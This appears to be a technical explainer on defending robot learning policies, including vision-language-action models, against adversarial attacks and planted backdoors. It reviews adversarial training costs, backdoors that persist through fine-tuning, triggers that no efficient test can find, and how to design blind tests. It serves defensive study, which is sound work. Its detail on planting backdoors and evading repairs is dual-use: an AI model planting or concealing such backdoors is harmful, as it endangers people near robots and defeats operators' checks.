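|---|---|---|---|
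| 0 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

Training against a change of two levels, which a person can't see, made the robot unreliable. It also didn't protect the robot, since the 32.5% accuracy is about what random guessing among three gestures would give. The set-up probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers retrained only the last few layers of the network, which limited how much it could adapt.

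For the lidar network, they used a generalisation of adversarial training that they call safety-domain training:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i,f_\theta(x_i)\big)+\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{x\in D_j}L\big(z_j,f_\theta(x)\big)$$

The first sum is the ordinary training loss. Each $D_j$ is a region of possible lidar scans, and $z_j$ is the safe response to all of them. Here the regions contain scans with an object less than 20 centimetres in front of the robot, and the safe response is any movement except forward. Training calculates an upper bound on the loss over each region instead of searching for a bad example, so a low bound guarantees safe behaviour throughout the region.

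| Requirement: never drive forward if | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Three neighbouring beams are under 20 cm, the rest under 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| One beam is under 20 cm, the rest under 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| One beam is under 20 cm, the rest under 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The controller with no safety requirement was the only one to finish every scenario, including a narrow hallway and a path around boxes. But Lechner and colleagues could construct a scan that made it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. The other three controllers were immune to such attacks, but the one with the strictest safety requirement could not perform its task at all.

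### Transient, systematic and conditional errors

The same drop in accuracy can affect a robot very differently depending on when the mistakes happen. Lechner and colleagues count an output as an error when its loss exceeds a threshold $\eta$, and they distinguish three patterns of error.

A transient error occurs at a single input, while every other input close to it gives an acceptable output. The sorting arm might open its gripper for one frame in the middle of a good run. A systematic error affects every input. The arm might always reach two centimetres too far left. A conditional error affects one set of inputs $D$ and spares the rest:

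$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\big[L(y,f_\theta(x))\big]>\eta\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\notin D}\big[L(y,f_\theta(x))\big]<\eta$$

The arm might miss only when a part lies near the edge of the tray. A backdoor also causes a conditional error by this definition, where $D$ is the set of frames that show the tape measure. Transient and systematic errors are the extreme cases: $D$ is a single input for a transient error and the whole dataset for a systematic one.

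The gesture network's mistakes were spread over all seven scenarios, so the researchers classed them as transient. Even a small loss of accuracy on separate images can ruin most runs if the robot cannot recover from a single mistake. If the arm opens its gripper by mistake in 0.1% of frames, and the mistakes are independent, a run of 150 frames has a 14% chance of containing at least one. At 1% of frames, the chance rises to 78%.

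The lidar controllers had conditional errors. Those trained to the two looser requirements failed only while driving forward, close to the boundary of the forbidden regions. According to a theorem in the paper, the expected loss outside the safety regions will be at least as high as inside them. This follows almost directly from the assumptions that training holds the loss inside the regions below some value and can't get the ordinary training loss that low. The theorem compares losses inside and outside the regions for the same network, so it doesn't prove that safety training made the network worse outside them. The driving tests are better evidence of that.

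The equivalent for the sorting arm would be trouble in conditions similar to those covered in training. An arm trained on frames with simulated objects beside the tray might sort well when the bench is empty or when those objects are present, but pause when someone leaves a coffee cup beside the tray. Engineers who test only with an empty bench and the simulated objects would miss the problem.

### Larger networks and better methods

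In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner, Amini and colleagues asked whether newer techniques had eliminated the loss of ordinary accuracy caused by adversarial training. They trained 456 models for driving, gesture recognition and lidar navigation. The techniques included larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions and adversarial weight perturbation, which adds worst-case noise to the network's weights during training. They conclude that the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness "by an order of magnitude".

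The driving results are the strongest support for this pessimism. Each network steered a simulated car 200 times in summer and winter conditions like those in its training data. Most of the normally trained networks completed every run without leaving the road. When trained with the larger pixel changes, no network could drive safely, although the enlarged network and the vision transformer held up longer. Adversarial training also made all the networks worse at handling a natural change in conditions, driving in autumn, which was missing from the training data.

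On the lidar task, making the network 16 times larger raised accuracy under the middle safety requirement from 76.3% to 78.5%. Without any safety requirement, even the smallest network reached 83.2%. None of the safety-trained networks reached the 80% that the researchers considered necessary for acceptable driving.

Gesture recognition gave a more hopeful result. The researchers trained the largest vision transformer, with 304 million parameters, against changes of 8 brightness levels and added weight perturbation. It classified 88.9% of new clean images and 89.7% of attacked validation images correctly. With normal training, the same network scored 85.9% and 20.8%. A much smaller transformer with normal training had the best clean score, 94.1%, but scored only 0.8% under attack. Compared with that smaller network, the adversarially trained one was about 5 points less accurate on clean images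 and 89 points more accurate under attack, which hardly fits the paper's conclusion. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often attacks happen and how much damage an ordinary mistake does.

### Whether large pretrained policies changed the trade-off

VLA models are much larger than any of these networks, and most start from extensive pretraining. In the most recent comparison, Zhang and colleagues applied the defence from Xu's group to three VLA models. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 use two cameras, and the attack on OpenVLA-OFT in this comparison put a patch in both views.

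| Model and suite | Clean, before | Clean, after | Patch, before | Patch, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Goal | 79.2% | 77.2% | 0.0% | 60.4% |
| OpenVLA, Long | 53.8% | 51.0% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 97.2% | 96.4% | 22.2% | 96.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 93.2% | 92.6% | 10.0% | 85.2% |
| π0, Goal | 93.8% | 92.2% | 49.6% | 89.4% |
| π0, Long | 81.0% | 78.6% | 32.8% | 72.6% |

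The clean loss is 0.6 to 2.8 points, and the gain is 27.6 to 75.2 points. Each figure comes from about 500 episodes, so any one of the losses could be due to chance, but all six comparisons show a loss. On these numbers, the trade-off looks far better than it did for the driving networks.

Pretraining and size may explain some of the improvement, as the result for the largest gesture network suggests. But the tests also differ in ways that favour the VLA models. A patch leaves about 95% of the image untouched, while the earlier attacks could change every pixel. The patch defence also has a term that preserves the features of clean frames, which the basic adversarial objective lacks. The second study by Lechner's group compared networks of different sizes under the same attack, but the largest had 304 million parameters and none was a VLA model. None of these studies trained a VLA model and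 a small controller against the same attack with the same method, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from size and pretraining rather than from the attack and the objective.

A small clean loss can still outweigh a large gain if attacks are rare. If retraining costs $c$ points of success on clean runs and gains $g$ points on attacked ones, it raises average success only when the attacked share of runs exceeds

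$$q=\frac{c}{c+g}$$

For the six rows above, that share ranges from 0.8% for OpenVLA-OFT on the long tasks to 9.2% for OpenVLA on the same suite. If a tape measure appears in one run out of a thousand, its frequency of 0.1% is well below all six values. The case for training against backdoors therefore depends on how bad a triggered run could be. A few more dropped parts a day may be acceptable if the training prevents one movement that injures someone.

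### Costs that the benchmark misses

Clean success on LIBERO can also stay high while a policy loses an ability that LIBERO seldom tests. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) trained SmolVLA, a small VLA model, on images with random changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. They wanted it to resist a coloured spotlight that cut the original model's success to zero. The training seemed to work on the suite of object-handling tasks, where the retrained model succeeded in 89.8% of trials under normal light and 93.2% under the spotlight.

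The researchers then removed all colour from the images. The original model's success rate fell from 89.4% to 10.0%, while the retrained model's hardly changed, at 90.5%, because it had learned to ignore colour. In tests on a real SO-101 arm, the instruction was to pick up either the red ball or the blue one. Under normal light, the original model succeeded in 78.8% of trials and the retrained model in 48.8%. The retrained model grasped the ball of the wrong colour in nine out of ten of its failures.

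Leaving hue unchanged during training and varying only the other properties fixed the problem. With this change, SmolVLA succeeded in 95.0% of the ball trials under normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight, better than the original under both conditions. On the larger π0.5, the differences under normal light were too small to distinguish from chance. The original model already picked the wrong colour so often that its accuracy could not have fallen much.

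Adversarial training could harm the sorting arm's policy in the same way. If the metal and plastic parts have the same shape, the policy has to tell them apart by colour and shine. Training on frames with random colours might weaken a backdoor that responds to green, but it could also leave the policy unable to tell which part the arm holds. Engineers should therefore list the features the task depends on, keep those fixed in simulated triggers, and test them separately after training.

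Training on varied disturbances doesn't always reduce ordinary performance, and it can help a lot when demonstrations are scarce. Guo and colleagues chose disturbances with a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which mostly trains on whichever type has done the most harm so far but keeps trying the others in case they have become worse. Across 17 types of disturbance, success rose by 12.6 points on π0 and 10.4 on OpenVLA. On a real FR5 arm under four types of disturbance, the method beat ordinary π0 by 65.6 points with 25 demonstrations and by 30 points with 100. A defender with several families of simulated triggers could use the same rule to decide which family to train on more.

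### Computing time and robot time

The compute needed for adversarial training depends mostly on the inner search. Ordinary training runs the network forward and backward once per batch. A search with $K$ steps adds about $K$ more such passes, so ten steps would make training take roughly eleven times as much compute. The patch defence keeps the added compute low by taking one search step per update and reusing the patch for the next batch. Its search also runs only through the encoders, skipping OpenVLA's large language model. The defence still needs 50,000 updates for each policy.

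Searches that play out whole episodes take much longer. Watanabe and colleagues needed 4 to 14 hours on one graphics card to find one worst-case spotlight. Training SmolVLA took about 114 hours on the same kind of card, with or without random image changes. Repeating the search only 50 times during training would add 200 to 700 hours, so the team sampled lighting conditions at random, as Lu and colleagues did with camera interference. Guarantees also require more training. In the second study by Lechner and colleagues, the lidar networks trained for 2,000 passes through the data with a safety requirement and 20 without one.

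Reusing the result of adversarial training saves computing time. Zhang and colleagues subtracted a visual encoder's original weights from its adversarially trained weights, then added the difference to the encoder of a policy for other tasks. One such transfer raised OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Goal suite with both cameras attacked from 22.2% to 87.2%, but lowered its success on clean runs by 4.2 points. Averaging the differences from two suites worked better, but only after the average was rescaled. The two differences pointed in nearly unrelated directions, so their average was about a quarter shorter than either. Scaling it back to the original length gave 95.4% success under attack and no loss on clean runs.

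Testing on a real arm remains slow. Zhang and colleagues ran 100 trials of each of four tasks under each condition on a PiPER arm. With a printed patch in view, transferred weights raised average success from 20.3% to 45.8%, close to the 48.5% from retraining on the task itself. They report success without the patch only for the original policies, so it is unknown whether either method reduces ordinary performance on the arm. Transfer also requires policies that share a design and starting weights, and any gaps in the original training carry over. OpenVLA models protected this way still failed in at least 98% of trials against the attention patch.

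## When the real trigger was not among those simulated

The attention patch at least belonged to the same family as the patches used in training. The sorting arm's engineers have never seen the real trigger, and it may not resemble any that they simulate.

### What a low training loss leaves open

Let $S$ be the set of simulated triggers, and let $x\oplus s$ be the frame $x$ with trigger $s$ added. Suppose training has gone well, so the average loss is at most a small number $\epsilon$ for every simulated trigger:

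$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)}\big[\mathrm{loss}(\pi(x\oplus s),\,a)\big]\le\epsilon\quad\text{for all } s\in S$$

Let $\tau$ be a trigger outside $S$, such as the tape measure, that appears in none of the training frames. Let $\pi'$ be a second policy that takes the attacker's action whenever $\tau$ is in view and otherwise does what $\pi$ does. The two policies have the same loss on every clean frame and every simulated trigger, so the engineers cannot tell from those losses which policy they have, even if $\epsilon$ is zero.

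Training may still help in practice, because a network that learns to ignore many objects may ignore others too. To guarantee this, the engineers would have to assume that similar triggers have similar effects. If the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between triggers, then the loss with $\tau$ in view is at most $\epsilon+K\,d(\tau,S)$, where $d(\tau,S)$ is the distance from $\tau$ to the nearest simulated trigger. But a backdoor can make $K$ very large exactly where the defender needs it to be small. For example, An and colleagues' trigger was an upside-down cup, and the same cup had little effect when upright.

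Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data is the extreme case, in which $S$ is empty. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou et al.) reports that after such fine-tuning, its persistent backdoor had an average success rate of 91.0% in simulation and 79.8% on a real arm, compared with 38.8% and 36.6% for BadVLA. The simulation average covers three VLA models, of which π0.5 had the lowest rate, at 85.9%. On the real arm, the 79.8% reflects a drop in task success from an already low 28.3% without the trigger, a blue mug, to about 5% with it.

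Image compression, added noise and resetting up to a fifth of the model's modules all left attack success above 87% in simulation. Zhou and colleagues didn't test adversarial training, which would at least train the policy on unusual objects paired with correct actions.

### A new object, a new family, or several conditions at once

In the mildest case, the real trigger is a new member of a family used in training, such as a tape measure when the engineers simulated cups and tools. Some protection usually carries over, as it did when Geiping and colleagues trained image classifiers with pieces of other photographs. However, an average over many triggers can hide the one that matters. If the arm sorts correctly with 990 out of 1,000 test objects, it still fails with ten, and the attacker needs only one of them.

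It is harder to prepare for a trigger from a new family, such as the robot's starting pose when the engineers simulated only patches and objects. Even among image triggers, Gao and colleagues found that small patches and image-wide patterns needed different training. Training against one family sometimes protects against another. For example, I-BAU searches for pixel changes, but it also weakened a backdoor triggered by warping the image.

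A trigger can also require several conditions at once, and *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* shows that such backdoors exist in VLAs. Suppose engineers list 20 objects, 10 starting poses and 50 phrases that an attacker might use.

| Conditions present together | Combinations |
|---|---|
| One | 20 + 10 + 50 = 80 |
| Two of different kinds | 200 + 1,000 + 500 = 1,700 |
| Three of different kinds | 20 × 10 × 50 = 10,000 |

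At one minute per run, the 80 single conditions take 80 minutes and the 10,000 triples take almost seven days of continuous running. Training on the single conditions does little against a backdoor that needs all three conditions, because the arm sorts correctly in all of those runs and there is almost no error to correct.

Putting an object, a pose and a phrase in every run saves some time, because a careful schedule can then cover all 1,700 pairs in 1,000 runs. But each run contains only one triple, so those runs cover only a tenth of the triples. Removing an input helps far more. If the arm always receives the same built-in instruction, only 200 combinations of object and pose remain. The attacker also has to make all the conditions occur together on the factory floor, which some attackers couldn't do, but needing them all makes it less likely that anyone will set off the backdoor by accident.

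*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) measures how adding conditions to a trigger affects the search for it in language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each backdoored model produced a fixed hostile sentence only when its input contained all of $k$ chosen strings. The defender used an existing search method to propose inputs, ran the model on them, and recorded which ones activated the backdoor. The defender then trained a second model on these examples to recognise triggered inputs.

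With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than someone who knew the true trigger rule. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many. With nine, some runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. A robot's trigger conditions can be spread over its camera, joints and instruction, so a search on a VLA model might fail with fewer conditions, but Kaneko's experiment doesn't show whether it would.

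### Different patterns, same backdoor

A defender can find the trigger and train the model to ignore it, yet leave the backdoor in place. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, studied this in image classifiers. They averaged the change that the original trigger makes to the network's internal features to get a direction in feature space. In one CIFAR-10 classifier, they moved the features of clean images along this direction by 60% of the trigger's own effect, and the probability of the attacker's class rose from about 7% to about 90%.

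They then searched for pixel changes that produced the attacker's class and also moved the features in that direction. These alternative triggers look different from the original. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 after each of two repairs, neural attention distillation and BAN. Random guessing would give 10%. BAN fine-tunes the network under worst-case noise on its neurons, much like latent adversarial training.

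| Original trigger | BAN: original | BAN: alternative | Distillation: original | Distillation: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Warped image | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Different pattern for each image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

A defender who tested only the original trigger would conclude that both repairs had worked. But these figures may exaggerate how much of the backdoor remained. Abad and colleagues optimised each alternative trigger for a single image, whereas an attacker who leaves an object on a bench needs it to work in many frames. They also don't report running the same search on classifiers that never had a backdoor, so some of these successes may come from accidental weaknesses rather than the backdoor.

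They also searched backdoored classifiers for any error at all, and the search ended in the attacker's class less often than in most other classes. For the warping backdoor, it did so only 1.03% of the time. The search finds the nearest error, which for most images doesn't involve the backdoor. Adversarial training with such a search would therefore work almost entirely on other weaknesses.

### When a stand-in trigger would help

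If many patterns activate one backdoor, training against any of them might disable it. Neural Cleanse disabled a backdoor in an image classifier by training against an inaccurate reconstruction of the trigger, but this often failed in Chen and colleagues' game-playing agents.

An invented example shows what makes the difference. Suppose a feature $h$ inside the arm's network equals 1 when either the tape measure or a stand-in object is in view, and 0 otherwise. The stand-in also has a feature of its own, $e$, which equals 1 only for that object. With a metal part on the tray, the left bin's lead over the right bin is

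$$\text{lead}=2-w\,h+v\,e$$

At the start, $w=3$ and $v=0$, so the lead is −1 with either object in view and the arm picks the wrong bin. The engineers train on the stand-in until its lead reaches 1. Lowering $w$ increases the lead for both objects, but raising $v$ increases it only for the stand-in. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount because $h$ and $e$ are both 1. Training therefore ends at $w=2$ and $v=1$, where the tape measure's lead is 0 and the arm favors neither bin.

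With more stand-ins, each with its own separate feature, all of them push $w$ down, but only one pushes on the weight of each separate feature. With $m$ stand-ins, $w$ falls by $2m/(m+1)$.

| Stand-ins | Final $w$ | Lead with a stand-in | Lead with the tape measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

So stand-ins help most when they activate the same internal feature as the real trigger and have little else in common. If the tape measure acts through a different feature, its lead stays at −1 however many stand-ins the engineers use, and the training loss is the same in both cases.

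Abad and colleagues tried a version of this defence by fine-tuning classifiers on their alternative triggers with the correct labels, but it mostly failed. In the CIFAR-10 network with the patch backdoor, the same alternative triggers still succeeded 97.7% of the time afterwards, and newly searched ones 97.2%. The defence worked better against the backdoor that uses a different pattern for each image, where newly searched triggers succeeded 10.4% of the time, but this rose to 73.8% when the search could make changes four times as large.

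This was a weak version of adversarial training, because the researchers generated the triggers once and didn't search again as the model changed. Each image also had its own trigger, so the network could correct them one by one. The results cover only the alternative triggers, though a defender would most want to know what happened to the original patch.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

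A wider or longer search doesn't always find the trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a trigger can be a very small change to the input that no practical search can find. They consider a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client, and their guarantees depend on what the client can inspect.

A company can put a backdoor in any classifier it trains for a client. If the client can only run the model, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored version and the original differ. Someone with the secret key can change the output for any input by altering that input slightly. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

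The trigger works like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the key's owner can produce. Reading the weights may reveal that the model contains a signature check but doesn't help anyone find a working trigger. Seeing past triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones either, so the engineers couldn't use triggers from recorded incidents to simulate future ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer and random first-layer weights, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored network from an honest one, even given all the weights and the training data. The company can plant these backdoors while following the agreed training procedure, by tampering only with its random numbers. The proof for one kind of network assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to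 solve, and the proof for the other assumes that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random graph. Unlike the signature version, these backdoors use the same change on every input, so anyone who has seen one triggered input can reuse the trigger. One recorded incident could therefore give the defender the real trigger to train against.

These proofs matter for adversarial training because its inner search is also an efficient algorithm. The search can miss a trigger that lies inside the allowed set $B$, so the measured worst-case loss may be low while the true one is high. Goldwasser and colleagues similarly conclude that, for any training method that produces robust classifiers, a dishonest company could return a classifier that appears just as robust but can be fooled on every input.

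The guarantee against someone who reads the weights doesn't extend to VLA models. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the lattice-based version is flawed because a user without the key can find adversarial examples at least as strong as the key holder's. Their own construction works for deep networks, and even someone with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one. But it requires a fixed, random first layer, whereas VLA models normally learn their first layers from data. The later layers also must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The backdoor has a different effect as well, making two very different inputs produce almost the same output.

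Other researchers have studied networks closer to those people use. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues work on pretrained image classifiers in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026). They note that an earlier extension to arbitrary networks and language models relies on a form of program obfuscation that is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also targets modern classifiers and reports resistance to several defences in experiments, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

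An attacker who can only supply falsely labelled data can't get this kind of cryptographic protection. Kaneko proves this by treating the poisoned training run as a procedure that learns to recognise the trigger from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and recognise the trigger just as well. So the attacker can't use this method to plant a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

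Kaneko tested this on four language models, using two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models detected triggered lists with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the rule mixed all 16 positions, both sides' accuracy stayed at about 50%, the same as random guessing.

The theorem offers limited reassurance about the sorting arm because it assumes that the defender already has a representative set of triggered examples, and the engineers have none. The theorem also covers only attacks that work through false labels, which excludes the red-square attack on the racing game.

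### Removing a backdoor without finding it

No test can reliably tell whether a model has an undetectable backdoor, but a defender who treats every model as suspect doesn't need such a test. Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 proofs, compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The most thorough defense is to train a new model from scratch with fresh random numbers. This discards anything the company hid in the weights, but it doesn't remove poison from the training data.

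Engineers can apply adversarial training without knowing whether the arm has a backdoor, but it can reduce performance when no trigger is present, and it doesn't always work. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a network with one extra layer so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent never changes it, whatever the loss. A defender would notice that training had no effect. Their 2022 paper leaves open whether a backdoor can resist training in this way and also stay hidden from someone who reads the weights.

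The same paper proposes adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the model's outputs. This neutralises triggers much smaller than the noise. Noise strong enough to hide a tape measure would probably hide the metal parts too. An attacker who knows the noise level can also choose a larger trigger.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for some tasks, a defender can remove a backdoor's effects without detecting the backdoor. Their method for linear tasks never runs the model on the suspicious input. Suppose a model should use a part's position $x$ to predict how far the arm must move, $y=0.5x$, and an attacker has planted a wrong answer at $x=4$. The defender runs the model at 6 and 8 instead, gets 3 and 4, and extends the line back to 4, which gives the correct answer, 2. The defender repeats this with randomly chosen pairs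 of points and takes the median, so a few wrong answers don't spoil the result.

The method needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the size of the input. But extending a line magnifies errors. If the answer at 6 is too high by 0.1, the result at 4 is too high by 0.2. With $n$ input numbers, the basic version guarantees an error of at most $\delta$ only if the model is normally accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image contains 150,528 numbers, so guaranteeing an error of at most one centimetre would require the arm to be normally accurate to within about three nanometres. The proof also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over their range, which is not true of camera images.

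The same paper covers tasks whose correct answers are close to a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. It also shows that no such method can work for every task. A defender who can only query the model and knows nothing about the task's structure will generally need about as much data as it takes to train a new model.

The engineers could use the same idea without the proof. They could cut the part and tray out of the current frame, paste them onto several backgrounds from their own clean runs, and use the policy's most common output. A tape measure lying elsewhere on the bench would then never reach the policy, but anything inside the cut-out area still would. The method also wouldn't protect against a trigger in the arm's starting pose.

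## Testing the trained policy before deployment

The engineers have trained the sorting arm against patches, objects and starting poses. They don't know that the backdoor's trigger is a tape measure, so they can't test for it directly. But they can plant other backdoors in copies of the policy, train the copies in the same way, and see whether those backdoors survive. This tests the training method, but they also need to test the policy they will deploy, using triggers that weren't used in its training.

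### Planting backdoors for a blind test

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes blind tests from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) planted backdoors in some models and left others clean. Research teams submitted repair software, and NIST ran it on the unlabelled models using its own machines with no network connection, so nobody could solve a case by hand. NIST then scored the repaired models on clean and triggered inputs that it had withheld.

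TrojAI covered image, text, cybersecurity and game-playing models, but no vision-language-action (VLA) models. Nobody appears to have published a blind test of adversarial training on a robot policy with a planted backdoor. The design below adapts NIST's procedure and is meant to avoid weaknesses in published evaluations. Its numbers are illustrative.

1. Divide the trigger families. The defender lists the families it will simulate. A separate planting team uses some triggers from those families and some from others, such as an object's state or an event over time. Lu and colleagues' tests of camera attacks, for example, included no held-out types.
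2. Plant the backdoors. The team makes 12 copies of the policy. Four get a trigger from a family on the list, four get one from a held-out family, and four get the same extra training without a backdoor. The team checks that each backdoor works and that clean performance is still close to normal.
3. Train without knowing the triggers. The defender receives the copies in random order, with a set of clean runs, and chooses every setting by a rule written in advance. This rules out using results with the trigger present, as Casper and colleagues did when choosing layers.
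4. Run the controls. Each copy also goes through clean fine-tuning and training with random alterations, and one version stays as it was. With adversarial training, that makes 48 policies.
5. Test whole episodes with the planted trigger, with new triggers and with none. The people who judge each run don't know which policy they are watching. They also search every policy for other triggers, since Abad and colleagues found that a repair can stop the original trigger and leave others working. The four copies without a backdoor show how many of these come from accidental weaknesses.
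6. Reveal the triggers and retire them. The same limit applies to auditing games, in which people look for behaviours planted in a language model. According to *AuditBench* (2026), nobody can repeat such a game once the players know the answer.

The random alterations should match the adversarial ones in type, size and frequency, but without the search for the worst case. Otherwise the engineers can't tell whether the search was worth its cost. Clean fine-tuning should use the same number of updates, because extra training sometimes weakens a backdoor by itself. Suppose the backdoored copies give these averages:

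| Treatment | Attack success, trained families | Attack success, held-out families | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 80% | 78% | 95% |
| Random alterations | 20% | 70% | 94% |
| Adversarial training | 8% | 68% | 91% |

On the trained families, random alterations achieve most of the reduction that adversarial training does, with less harm to ordinary sorting. Without the controls, adversarial training would look excellent on these families. On the held-out families, clean fine-tuning accounts for 16 of the 26 points gained, and the backdoors still usually work.

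TrojAI combined the two measures into one score, called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}$$

$A$ is the attack success rate and $C$ is clean performance, each measured before and after the repair. In the example, adversarial training scores 0.88 on the trained families and 0.26 on the held-out ones, so an average of the two would hide the low held-out score. Fidelity also doesn't measure task success when the trigger is present, so the engineers should report that separately.

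On TrojAI's language-model leaderboard, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52 and left average attack success at 66%. Another entry reduced attack success to about 41%, but its models scored only 25% on a broad multiple-choice test, about the same as guessing. Reese and colleagues call complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem.

The programme's results are also a reason to insist on held-out families. Many backdoor detectors for image classifiers did poorly when the evaluators ran them on models from other rounds of the competition. One team's detectors, for example, did well on models from the third round but badly on those from the second and fourth. These detectors did not remove backdoors, but a training method can become just as specialised.

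### Running whole episodes

A trigger can cause harm that continues after it has gone. Checking the policy's actions on thousands of separate frames with triggers added would be quicker, but it would miss this harm. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured it in LIBERO with the VLA model OpenVLA-OFT. They placed an adversarial patch in both camera views and waited until it began to change the arm's actions. They then removed the patch after different delays and let the policy continue with clean images.

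One control used a random patch of the same size as the adversarial patch. Two others left the images clean and added errors to the arm's actions, as large as those the adversarial patch caused. The errors pointed in a new random direction each time in one of these controls and kept the same direction throughout the run in the other. The table shows task success on the suite of long tasks.

| Removed after | Adversarial patch | Random patch | Errors in random directions | Errors in one direction |
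|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 77.9% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| 0.4 seconds | 70.7% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.8 seconds | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 2 seconds | 36.2% | 95.7% | 89.9% | 87.0% |

The policy succeeded in all of these episodes without interference, but failed in nearly two-thirds of them after two seconds of interference, even though every later image was clean. The controls show that neither the size of the errors nor their steady direction fully explains the failures, and the cause is still unknown.

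No object left the workspace in any run, and every failed run ended because time ran out. More runs might have succeeded with a longer time limit, so testers should set the limit in advance.

Wu and colleagues tested one kind of adversarial patch in simulation. They did not test planted backdoors, but a backdoor trigger that appears briefly could do similar harm. If someone leaves the trigger, a tape measure, on the bench for two seconds, the arm may already have carried a metal part most of the way to the right-hand bin by the time they pick it up. The test should therefore include brief triggers, and testers should record where the part ends up.

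Comparing runs with and without a trigger works best when both start from exactly the same state. LIBERO's standard snapshots leave out details such as the gripper's internal command, so a restored run can drift from the original. Testers should first check that an unaltered run repeats exactly when restored from a snapshot.

The same study shows why the random control has to match the attack. Wu and colleagues trained some policies on images with ordinary corruption and others on images with adversarial patches. They tested each policy with a new patch in view, giving it control 0.4 seconds after the patch took effect. Policies trained on ordinary corruption had a 7.7% success rate on the long tasks, the same as with no defence, while three versions of patch training gave 41% to 49%. But the study didn't train a policy on random patches of the same size, so the gain might have come from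 practice with patches in general rather than with optimised ones.

### What no failures in 300 episodes means

Suppose the arm goes through 300 triggered episodes and never shows the attacker's behaviour. Let $p$ be the chance that it does so in one episode. If the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

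$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

If a policy completes 300 test episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one such test in twenty would finish without a failure. When there are no failures, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of episodes. At one minute each, 300 episodes take five hours, and lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 episodes, or 50 hours. A single failure in 300 episodes raises the bound to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

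This calculation needs a narrow definition of failure, such as putting a metal part in the right-hand bin, because an arm that succeeds in 95% of clean runs would fail about 15 of the 300 runs even without a trigger. To measure all failures, the engineers can run each episode twice from the same start, with and without the trigger. Suppose 12 pairs fail only with the trigger and 9 fail only without it. The trigger's estimated effect is 3 extra failures in 300 runs, or 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 4 points. The test would be too small to show whether the trigger does any harm.

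Episodes are often less independent than they look. Fu and colleagues calculate confidence intervals for their run-time defence, TrustVLA, as if the 500 runs in each group were independent, but each group consists of ten tasks repeated 50 times each. In a smaller check of 50 triggered runs on the hardest suite, all five failures came from two of the ten tasks.

The same problem would affect the sorting arm if the engineers tested ten objects 30 times each. A backdoor that responds to an object will probably respond to it in most runs, so these 300 runs sample only ten objects. If none of them sets off a backdoor, the 95% upper bound on the share of objects that do is 26%, not 1%.

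If training removes all four planted backdoors from the held-out families, up to 53% of similar backdoors could still survive it, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound below 10% would take 29 backdoored copies of the policy with no survivors, and running more episodes on each copy would not reduce the number needed.

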